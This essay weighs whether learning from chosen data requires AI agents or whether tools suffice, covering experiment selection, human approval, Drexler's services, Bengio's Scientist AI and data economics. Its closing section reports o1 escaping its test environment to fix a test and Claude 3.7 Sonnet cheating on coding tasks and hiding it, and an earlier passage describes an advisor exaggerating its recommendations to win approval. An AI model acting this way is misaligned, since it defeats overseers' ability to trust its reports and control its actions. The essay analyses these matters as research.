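*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) tests how well agents choose training examples for a model that answers questions about images. In one run, the model's average score was 29.0 without further training and 32.4 after training on 10,000 random examples. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, then tried different mixtures of sources and raised the score to 33.6 within six further attempts, mainly by taking nearly equal numbers of examples from each source. Random examples had thus provided almost three-quarters of the total improvement. The agent kept whichever mixture scored best on the same tests, so some of the remaining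 gain may be luck.

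## Whether choosing data requires an agent

One of the AI agents that selected training text produced a slightly higher prediction error than random selection did, although it was free to choose at random. Gwern's "trivial proof" of premise 1 seems to rule out such a result, since an agent that can refrain from acting should never do worse than a tool.

### The option of not acting

The policies open to a tool are among those open to an agent. If V(π) measures how well a policy π performs, then

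highest V(π) open to an agent ≥ highest V(π) open to a tool.

This proof compares the best policies that exist, but a developer gets the policy that a system has learned from limited experience. A system with more policies to choose from also has more bad ones to reject. Gwern concedes part of this by saying that the proof holds "assuming sufficient data" for the agent to "learn to stop acting" where actions don't help. Where they do help, the agent needs "a distant enough horizon to pay for the exploration".

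Suppose a laboratory procedure works half the time. A tool can only report the results, while an agent can also try 20 changes to the procedure, each of which either lowers the success rate to 40% or raises it to 60%. The agent tests each change until either successes or failures lead by 15, and adopts it if successes lead. This takes about 75 attempts per change and keeps the chance of adopting at least one harmful change below 5%. Stopping at a lead of eight would halve the attempts, but if all 20 changes were harmful, the agent would have more than a 50% chance of adopting at least one.

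If all 20 changes are harmful, the agent spends 1,500 attempts learning not to change the procedure, and has about 150 fewer successes than the tool. If one is helpful, the agent is about 135 successes behind after the tests and needs another 1,350 attempts to catch up. In a laboratory that makes only 1,500 attempts, the agent therefore does worse than the tool in both cases. In one that makes 100,000, a single helpful change gives the agent about 9,700 more successes than the tool.

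Language models have run into this problem. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) had models mix 40 simulated ingredients into a good material with as few experiments as possible. Some models could only run experiments, while others could also write programs to plan them. The second group could have ignored the extra option, yet Rowstron and Chadha found "surprisingly little automatic benefit" from it. Some models wrote useful programs, but others spent their time on debugging or on searches too large to finish.

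In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) let five language models choose experiments from seven existing data sets. In one version, the models could consult the statistical methods used as the benchmark, so they could have matched it by following the recommendations. On average, they still fell short of the best statistical method.

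### Four ways to screen compounds

Gwern's own example of a tool is a program that predicts which chemical compounds will make useful drugs and leaves the trials to doctors. It is a passive learner if it trains on a fixed collection of results. But it could also help choose which compound to test next, and a developer can divide that work in several ways:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the next test | How much of the saving in tests survives |
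|---|---|---|
| Fixed scoring rule | a formula | all, if the rule suits the problem |
| Recommendation and approval | a model, subject to a person's approval | all, if approval doesn't alter or delay the choice |
| Loop within a budget | a model, until the budget runs out | all, if the model chooses as well as the best rule |
| Open-ended goal | a model that can also invent new tests and obtain new equipment | the same, plus whatever the new tests add |

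The scoring rule can work like the Bayesian optimisation in self-driving laboratories, for instance by adding a multiple of the uncertainty to each compound's predicted activity. Its choices adapt to every result, but it involves no planning and no goal beyond the formula.

A fixed rule for choosing queries can keep the whole gain from active learning, because the bounds in learning theory are on the number of queries and don't depend on the learner having goals. The proofs of exponential gains also rely on fixed rules. Bisection, CAL, and Balcan and Long's narrow-band method all determine the next query from the earlier answers, and a technician could carry out the queries by hand.

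The scoring rule is a tool in Karnofsky's sense if a technician runs the tests. If the developer connects it to a robot instead, it carries out its own choices and is technically an agent, though a very limited one. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes agency as depending on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. The rule has only one kind of action and hardly any goal-directedness or intelligence.

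Gwern defines action much more broadly, including even a network selecting which part of an input to process. By that standard, nearly every modern AI system is somewhat agentic, including many that Karnofsky would call tools. This broader definition makes it easier to defend the claim that agents learn better, but the claim no longer implies that developers must build the kind of system that worried Karnofsky.

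Fixed rules also do well against language models. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) simulated searches among more than 18,000 genes, with five rounds of 128 tests each. On most data sets, the better of two fixed rules found more of the relevant genes than agents built on small language models. An agent built on a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found more than either rule on three of the five data sets. But it did about as well when the researchers shuffled the results it received, so its advantage came from its prior knowledge of genes, and it could probably have made all 640 choices before the first test.

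Newer models do respond to results. Akke and colleagues found that the models they studied responded too strongly and kept choosing candidates close to ones already tested, even though 92% of the models' written reasoning mentioned exploring. The models' knowledge of chemistry helped by about one batch of tests on average, but the margin of error included zero. The models beat the best statistical method on two of the seven data sets.

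Combining a language model with a statistical method may work better than using either alone. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes studies in which a language model supplied early hypotheses or adjusted the statistical method, and the two together outperformed the statistical method alone. It also describes a search for catalysts in which human experts, with the same 160 experiments, found a more active catalyst than a language model did in two runs.

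### When approval changes the choice

Having a person approve every recommended test doesn't change the number of tests needed. For example, bisection can locate the lowest toxic dose of a drug to within a thousandth of the possible range in ten tests, whether or not someone approves each one.

Requiring a supervisor's approval can change the choices but still preserve most of the gain. If a cautious supervisor shifts every dose so that, in the worst case, a test rules out only a quarter of the remaining range, the laboratory needs about 24 tests, and the number still grows only with log(1/ε). A ban does more damage, because if the supervisor forbids every dose in the tenth of the range that contains the answer, no number of tests can locate the answer within that tenth.

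The prospect of approval can also change what a system recommends. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) compares two ways to optimise advice. Suppose testing one compound is worth 10 points and the laboratory is 50% likely to approve the test, while testing another is worth 7 points and approval is 90% likely. A system that maximises the expected result recommends the second compound, because its expected value is 6.3 points, compared with 5 for the first. It could score higher by exaggerating the merits of whatever it recommends. A system that maximises the result assuming approval recommends the first compound and gains nothing from persuasion. Drexler warns that competition for users may still favour appealing advice over good advice.

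### Fast decisions and long chains of action

A person can't approve each choice when there are too many. If a robot arm picking up a cup adjusts its grip 100 times a second, a ten-second attempt involves 1,000 decisions. At five seconds per approval, a person would need 83 minutes, which is too slow to keep the cup from falling. A fixed rule is fast enough, but a developer may not know how to write one that grips a cup.

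Human interference also disrupts learning more when a task takes many steps. A person who vetoes 5% of the compounds a model recommends removes only one choice in 20. But if a person has a 5% chance of overriding each action in a 100-step task, only about 0.6% of attempts run entirely as the learner chose, and the rest may never reach the states it needs to learn about.

People can keep control without approving each action. Drexler proposes that advanced AI consist of many services with bounded tasks, and distinguishes three human roles. *Participation* means acting inside the process, which can slow it down. *Guidance* means setting objectives and judging results, and *monitoring* means watching for problems and intervening. People can guide and monitor from outside the process, which suits a model that runs experiments within a budget. Drexler expects speed to favour AI control of tactical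 decisions, such as trades on a financial market. But Drexler sees little pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because a system that can make excellent ones can also offer people excellent options.

Approval is even less of an obstacle in a simulator. Nobody needed to approve the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself, because moves in a simulated game affect nothing outside the computer. At five seconds a game, approving them all would have taken more than nine months without a break.

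Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report questions whether this separation can last. People and animals constantly choose where to look, what to read and whom to ask, and AI systems that do the same might eventually outperform those that don't. The review also suggests that if services are less effective than agents, someone will feel pressure to build agents. The first objection is strongest for long tasks in which every choice affects the next, and weaker for drug screening, where a formula can pick the most informative compound.

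### Questions nobody thought to list

A scoring rule can choose only from the tests on its list. If one of 1,000 compounds is active and the list contains only tests of single compounds, finding it takes about 500 tests, as slow as the search for the phishing message. Testing mixtures of compounds would cut that to ten. Real mixtures are less reliable because compounds can interfere with one another, but adding a new kind of test can still help more than choosing better among the old ones.

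Rowstron and Chadha expect adaptive systems to be most useful when the options are poorly specified, the instruments change or the objective evolves. They also tested whether models could discover the invented laws of simulated worlds by devising their own experiments. In the best of three runs, GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, but it found no more than three of the roughly five laws in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds.

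However, a model can propose a new test without having permission to run it. For example, it could suggest mixing compounds, and a person could add mixtures to the scoring rule's list. An open-ended agent saves the time people take to consider each suggestion, and it can try ideas they would reject. That may be a large practical advantage, but it comes from speed and authority, not from needing fewer tests.

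In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources available. He argues that because the tool is itself one of those resources, the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan, which could have the same effect by getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

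A commenter objected that a tool told to do a task "and stop" would have no reason to create an agent that keeps going. Armstrong replied that the tool could stop after suggesting a plan, and that plan could be to turn the tool into an agent. The reply is sound for a system that answers broad questions about strategy, but a rule that ranks compounds can't output such a plan. Armstrong's argument also assumes that an agent would achieve the goal better, so it is weaker wherever a tool with a good scoring rule would do as well.

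### A scientist that only predicts

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions without pursuing goals. It would also help choose experiments. The system would estimate how probable each theory is, then look for experiments with high information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the theories before the experiment − expected uncertainty afterwards.

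An experiment yields one bit of information if two equally probable theories predict opposite results, and none if they predict the same result. There are too many possible experiments to score them all, so a second network would learn to propose informative ones. It could train on simulated results, generated by picking an experiment and a theory and sampling the outcome that the theory predicts. People would then carry out the real experiments and add the results to the data.

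This is the arrangement in which a model recommends and a person approves. Under the same conditions, it can keep the full saving in experiments. But Bengio and colleagues also say that feeding the system's outputs and new observations into its next query would turn it into an agent, so they need a way to learn from new experiments without creating that loop.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise design. The Predictor trains on a fixed data set, and no training signal depends on what happens after people use its answers. Later observations can be used only by adding them to the data set for another training run. If every round of experiments needs a new run, a large model may get only a few rounds. A few rounds are enough for problems like the cut-off, where two achieved most of the saving, but not for learning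 a long chain of actions.

The 2026 paper's main theorem concerns safety:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among random untrained ones that fit the data equally well, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers should be small, because a dangerous Predictor would have to make many coordinated errors that training never rewards, but it doesn't measure either number. The theorem also doesn't show how much data the system would need to compete with an agent.

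The guarantee also covers only the Predictor. Developers can still turn it into an agent by adding a program that acts on its predictions, and the paper leaves the safety of such programs to other work. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, which is developing the design, presents this separation as an advantage because any agency would be in code that people can inspect. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a successful system would have the same alignment failures as an agent, meaning failures to do what people intend.

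### Learning from what others chose

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build agents, but expects tools and agents to specialise. Barak thinks predicting static data is the most efficient way to turn computing into intelligence, and that a light additional stage can then adapt the result to a particular use. Barak's example is GPT-3.5, which used about 99.9% of its computing to learn to predict text.

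Developers have since put far more computing into reinforcement learning, so that figure is out of date. A training stage's share of the computing also doesn't measure its share of the benefit, because a final stage that uses little computing can add abilities the model didn't gain in the first stage. But Barak's main point fits the gene searches, in which Claude's advantage came entirely from earlier training.

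That training was passive for the model, but people had actively gathered much of the data. Chemists chose which compounds to make, adjusted their plans after each result and published what they learned. A model trained on their papers benefits from those choices without choosing any data itself.

Data from AI agents can work in the same way. Once an active learner has found a cut-off with nine well-chosen labels, any passive learner can find it from the same nine. Likewise, once there is a recording of the ten-digit lock being opened, no one else who has it needs to search for the code. Drexler adds that widely used systems can pool their experience, so one user's correction improves the service for everyone.

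Reusing data that an agent chose doesn't give a passive model all the benefits of active learning. Examples chosen to train one model may be no better than random ones for another, and passive game-players did far worse than the active agents whose recordings they trained on. The agent's choices can also bias the passive model's predictions. Suppose 1% of a library's compounds are active, but 40% of those the agent chooses to test are. A passive model trained on the results will predict that far too many new compounds are active. If the agent logged each compound's chance of selection, a developer can correct this by giving more weight to the compounds that were unlikely to be selected, but not for kinds of compound that had no chance of selection.

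The record also stops at the agent's last test. If a virus mutates and the old compounds no longer work, someone has to choose new tests. Until then, one campaign of 10,000 tests can serve 100 companies as well as it serves one, if whoever ran it shares the results.

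## What a saving in data is worth in competition

If a company keeps its test results private, its rivals have to run their own tests, and a method that needs fewer tests saves them time and money. Premise 4 of the learning argument is that data is scarce enough for such savings to decide who wins. Whether this is true depends first on data's share of the total cost.

### The share of the cost

Suppose gathering data accounts for a share f of the cost of a project, and choosing the data well cuts that part k-fold. The new cost is 1 − f + f/k of the old one, so the whole project becomes cheaper by a factor of

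1 / (1 − f + f/k).

| Share spent on data | Twofold saving | Tenfold saving | Unlimited saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |

A tenfold saving in data, like the one Asghari and colleagues measured for comparisons of chatbot responses, is worth very little to a developer who spends only a tenth of the budget on data.

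The formula is a version of Amdahl's law, which Gwern uses to argue against human supervisors. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the whole process. But the law also limits the value of choosing data. If gathering data takes 10% of the time or resources, the figure in Gwern's other example, even an exponential reduction in the data needed raises output by only about a tenth.

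The share also rises when other costs fall. Suppose a laboratory spends 30% of its budget on experiments and 70% on reading, planning and analysis. A tenfold saving on experiments cuts its total cost by a factor of 1.37. If AI first makes everything except the experiments ten times cheaper, experiments account for 81% of the remaining cost, and the same tenfold saving cuts that cost by a factor of 3.7. Premise 4 could therefore become more plausible as AI improves.

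### What AI developers spend on data

According to the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had about $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025. It spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, which left about 30% for staff, data and everything else. Even if that 30% had all gone on data, and perfect selection had eliminated it, the company's total costs would have fallen by a factor of only 1.43.

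Developers have plenty of text and plenty of mathematics and coding problems that a program can check, but long, realistic tasks are scarcer. They buy many of these as *training environments*, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. For *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026), Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that supply them. Several put the price of a task at roughly $200 to $2,000. One supplier estimated that developers then spend about $2,400 on computing to train a model on each task.

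Buying tasks therefore accounts for 8% to 45% of the cost of this kind of training, so buying a tenth as many makes the training 1.07 to 1.7 times cheaper. For the rare software tasks that cost $20,000 each, it becomes about 5 times cheaper. These figures assume that the computing bill stays the same because the developer trains for longer on each task. If the computing bill falls in proportion to the number of tasks, this part of the training becomes ten times cheaper.

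For the company as a whole, the effect is smaller. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic was spending on computing and infrastructure at an annual rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. If environments cost it $1 billion a year, a tenfold saving on them would reduce its combined spending on both by about 2%. If they now cost $10 billion, the reduction would be 18%.

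These shares probably understate how much data matters, because some of the computing also produces data. When a model learns by trial and error, its attempts are the data, and laboratories also spend a great deal on experiments to find out which training methods work. Choosing those attempts and experiments better would reduce spending on computing, which is the larger expense.

Money may not be the tightest limit either. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said quality control was the hardest part of expanding. Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to manage them, check their work and make sure models can't get a high score by cheating. A developer that needs fewer tasks might therefore save more time than its budget suggests.

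### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Laboratory data is a stronger case for premise 4. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. But Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and that 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall notes that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

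Robots can relieve only some of this shortage. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who builds automated research systems, told Hall that the experiments laboratories can automate so far are mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Existing automated laboratories can also be too expensive for many researchers.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas, of which 2% are right, and can test 100 a year. If it tests ideas at random, it confirms two a year. If it ranks them first, and those it tests are three times as likely to be right, it confirms six, as many as three such laboratories testing at random. Experiments make up nearly all of the laboratory's costs, so a threefold saving in experiments is almost a threefold saving overall.

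But a tool can supply a ranking. In an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu expected AI to help by scoring hypotheses on qualities such as feasibility, novelty and expected value. Google's Co-Scientist already uses AI agents to debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, but according to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), experts still chose which ones to test in the lab. Of the four ways to screen compounds, this is closest to the one in which a model recommends and a person approves.

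Clinical trials are also limited by time, because choosing a better drug to test does not make a trial shorter. A company that runs ten two-year trials one after another can save 18 years if better selection puts the right drug first. If it runs all ten at once, better selection saves the cost of nine trials but no time.

### Turning a saving into a lead

A company that can build a system more cheaply than its rivals can build it sooner. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls g-fold every year, rivals without the new method catch up with a k-fold saving after t months, where g^(t/12) = k. The lead is therefore

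t = 12 × ln k / ln g months.

Here k must be the saving on the whole project, calculated with the cost-share formula. The formula for the lead also treats money saved on data the same as money saved on computing.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess that developers need about ten times less computing each year to reach the same ability. The 80% interval runs from 2 to 50. For a tenfold saving on data, these values give the following leads:

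| Share spent on data | Saving on the whole | Lead if g = 2 | Lead if g = 10 | Lead if g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.6 months | 2 weeks | 9 days |
| 30% | 1.37 | 5.4 months | 1.6 months | 1 month |
| 90% | 5.3 | 29 months | 8.7 months | 5.1 months |
| 100% | 10 | 40 months | 12 months | 7.1 months |

The faster the whole field improves, the less time a given saving buys.

Other estimates of g vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates it at about 3 from the falling prices of open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests that g might be 60 for developers catching up with a level others have already reached. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains depend on the amount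 of computing used, so a single g may not suit both large and small developers.

At the low end, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds only 1.6 when the data and model size stay the same. This fits Epoch AI's view that much of the progress comes from better data, including text written by other models. If so, g already includes much of what developers gain from choosing data. A developer who chooses data well may then only be keeping pace with rivals who do the same, and would fall behind by stopping.

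### How quickly rivals copy

The lead formula assumes that rivals never adopt the new method, but they usually do within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies also released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1.

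Since January 2026, the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, so the true lag could be nearer eight months. *Are open models catching up*, by SemiAnalysis, describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and others work out what it did and close the gap.

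If rivals need four months to work out a method and three more to train a model with it, a data saving nominally worth 12 months gives a lead of about seven.

Data can be harder to copy than a method, since a company can publish a model without publishing the results it learned from. But rivals can train on the model's answers. Epoch AI estimates that this could bring them close to the best models with several times less computing than they would otherwise need, though probably not ten times less. About four billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the ability of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to smaller models, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Rivals can't get a laboratory result from a model that never learned it, so a drug company can protect its test data better than a chatbot company can.

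### When a lead grows

A single saving puts a company ahead by a fixed amount of time. The lead grows only if the saving makes the next one easier to find. Suppose two developers both become ten times more efficient every year. If one of them finds an improvement that halves its costs, it stays 3.6 months ahead. If its better models also gather better data, so that its efficiency grows 12-fold a year, its lead grows to 5.5 months after two years and 8.4 months after five. The extra growth lasts only while rivals can't copy the data and each new round of data helps as much as the last.

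There are early signs of such a loop. Companies with many users can turn records of those users' work into training tasks, and Barber and Denain mention the coding company Cursor as one that could. AI also helps with the research itself. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of their working days by mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. That is evidence of faster programming, but it doesn't show how much faster the models improved.

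According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic says in its share prospectus that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. This is close to Gwern's prediction that agents will help design their successors. But a prospectus is meant to persuade investors, and choosing data is only one part of automating research. Epoch AI argues in a July 2026 report that even millions of virtual researchers might make only limited progress if their work is hard to divide and recombine.

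### What choosing costs

Choosing data has drawbacks that reduce k or raise other expenses. One is a biased sample, because a laboratory that tests only its highest-scoring ideas never learns whether it scored the others wrongly. It can check by picking a tenth of its tests at random. If those tests are useful only as a check, a tenfold saving becomes ninefold. Scientists may already be narrowing their choices, since nearly half of those in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said that AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work.

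Experiments can also cause irreversible harm. If each of 1,000 random tests has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 63%. A learner that needs only 100 tests reduces this to 10% if its tests are equally safe. But the most informative tests are often close to the limit of what is safe, as in a search for the lowest toxic dose. If each chosen test is ten times as risky as a random one, the chance of an accident is 63% again. Learning from recorded data avoids this risk because it requires no new tests.

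Human approval adds delay, and Amdahl's law gives the speedup from removing it. If a laboratory test takes two weeks and approval takes a day, removing the approver makes each round only 1.07 times faster. For the trading algorithm, where the person accounts for half the delay, each round becomes twice as fast. Approval therefore slows the process most when decisions are quick, but quick decisions usually produce data quickly too. When data is slow and expensive to gather, a day's delay matters much less. Robots are an exception, because they make many decisions a second but can collect real-world experience only as fast as their arms move.

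### Paying for work instead of advice

The economic argument requires only that customers prefer a finished job to instructions for doing it, so it holds even when data is plentiful. Coding provides strong evidence that customers do have this preference. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Reading that many lines once, at 100 a minute, would take an engineer 89 hours, and a system that only gave advice would have left the engineer to write the translation as well.

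Customers pay for AI agents. The investment-research firm PitchBook, in *Anthropic* (2026), put the annual recurring revenue of the coding agent Claude Code at $2.5 billion and rising. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said that customers were using more agents to complete more steps, and that businesses provided roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue.

Two examples help to separate the two arguments, because only one argument applies to each. Barber and Denain found fast-growing demand for training tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. An agent discovers almost nothing of value by filing an expense report, yet companies are paying to build agents that do it. In drug research, choosing the next test well can save a lot of expensive data, but the experts using Co-Scientist kept that choice for themselves. Developers seem to build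 agents where customers want the work done, whether or not the agents gather useful data.

A model that has to complete long tasks learns partly from its own attempts, because recordings can't cover every situation its mistakes lead to. Demand for finished work therefore creates demand for active learning. But much of that learning takes place in simulated environments, and it would be worth far less to developers if customers only wanted advice.

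### Whether competence brings agency by itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven and more like agents, and that engineers can't make them docile just by wanting to. If this is right, a developer who wanted only a very capable tool would end up with an agent anyway, so cost shares and lead times hardly matter.

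Their examples include o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, sometimes hid it. These cases are good evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for. They also argue that longer tasks require more initiative. Barber and Denain's interviewees also worried about cheating. They named resistance to it as the most important quality of a training environment, although they thought models had improved in the past year.

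But developers had trained both models by rewarding them for completing tasks, so the examples are weak evidence about a system that learns only to predict, and no evidence about a formula that ranks compounds. Language models could also answer a wide range of questions long before they could carry out extended tasks, which suggests that a system can become broadly competent without becoming much of an agent. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves add that laboratories are trying to make their models agentic because users want this and investors are excited about it. That makes it hard to tell from today's models how much agency would have appeared without that effort.
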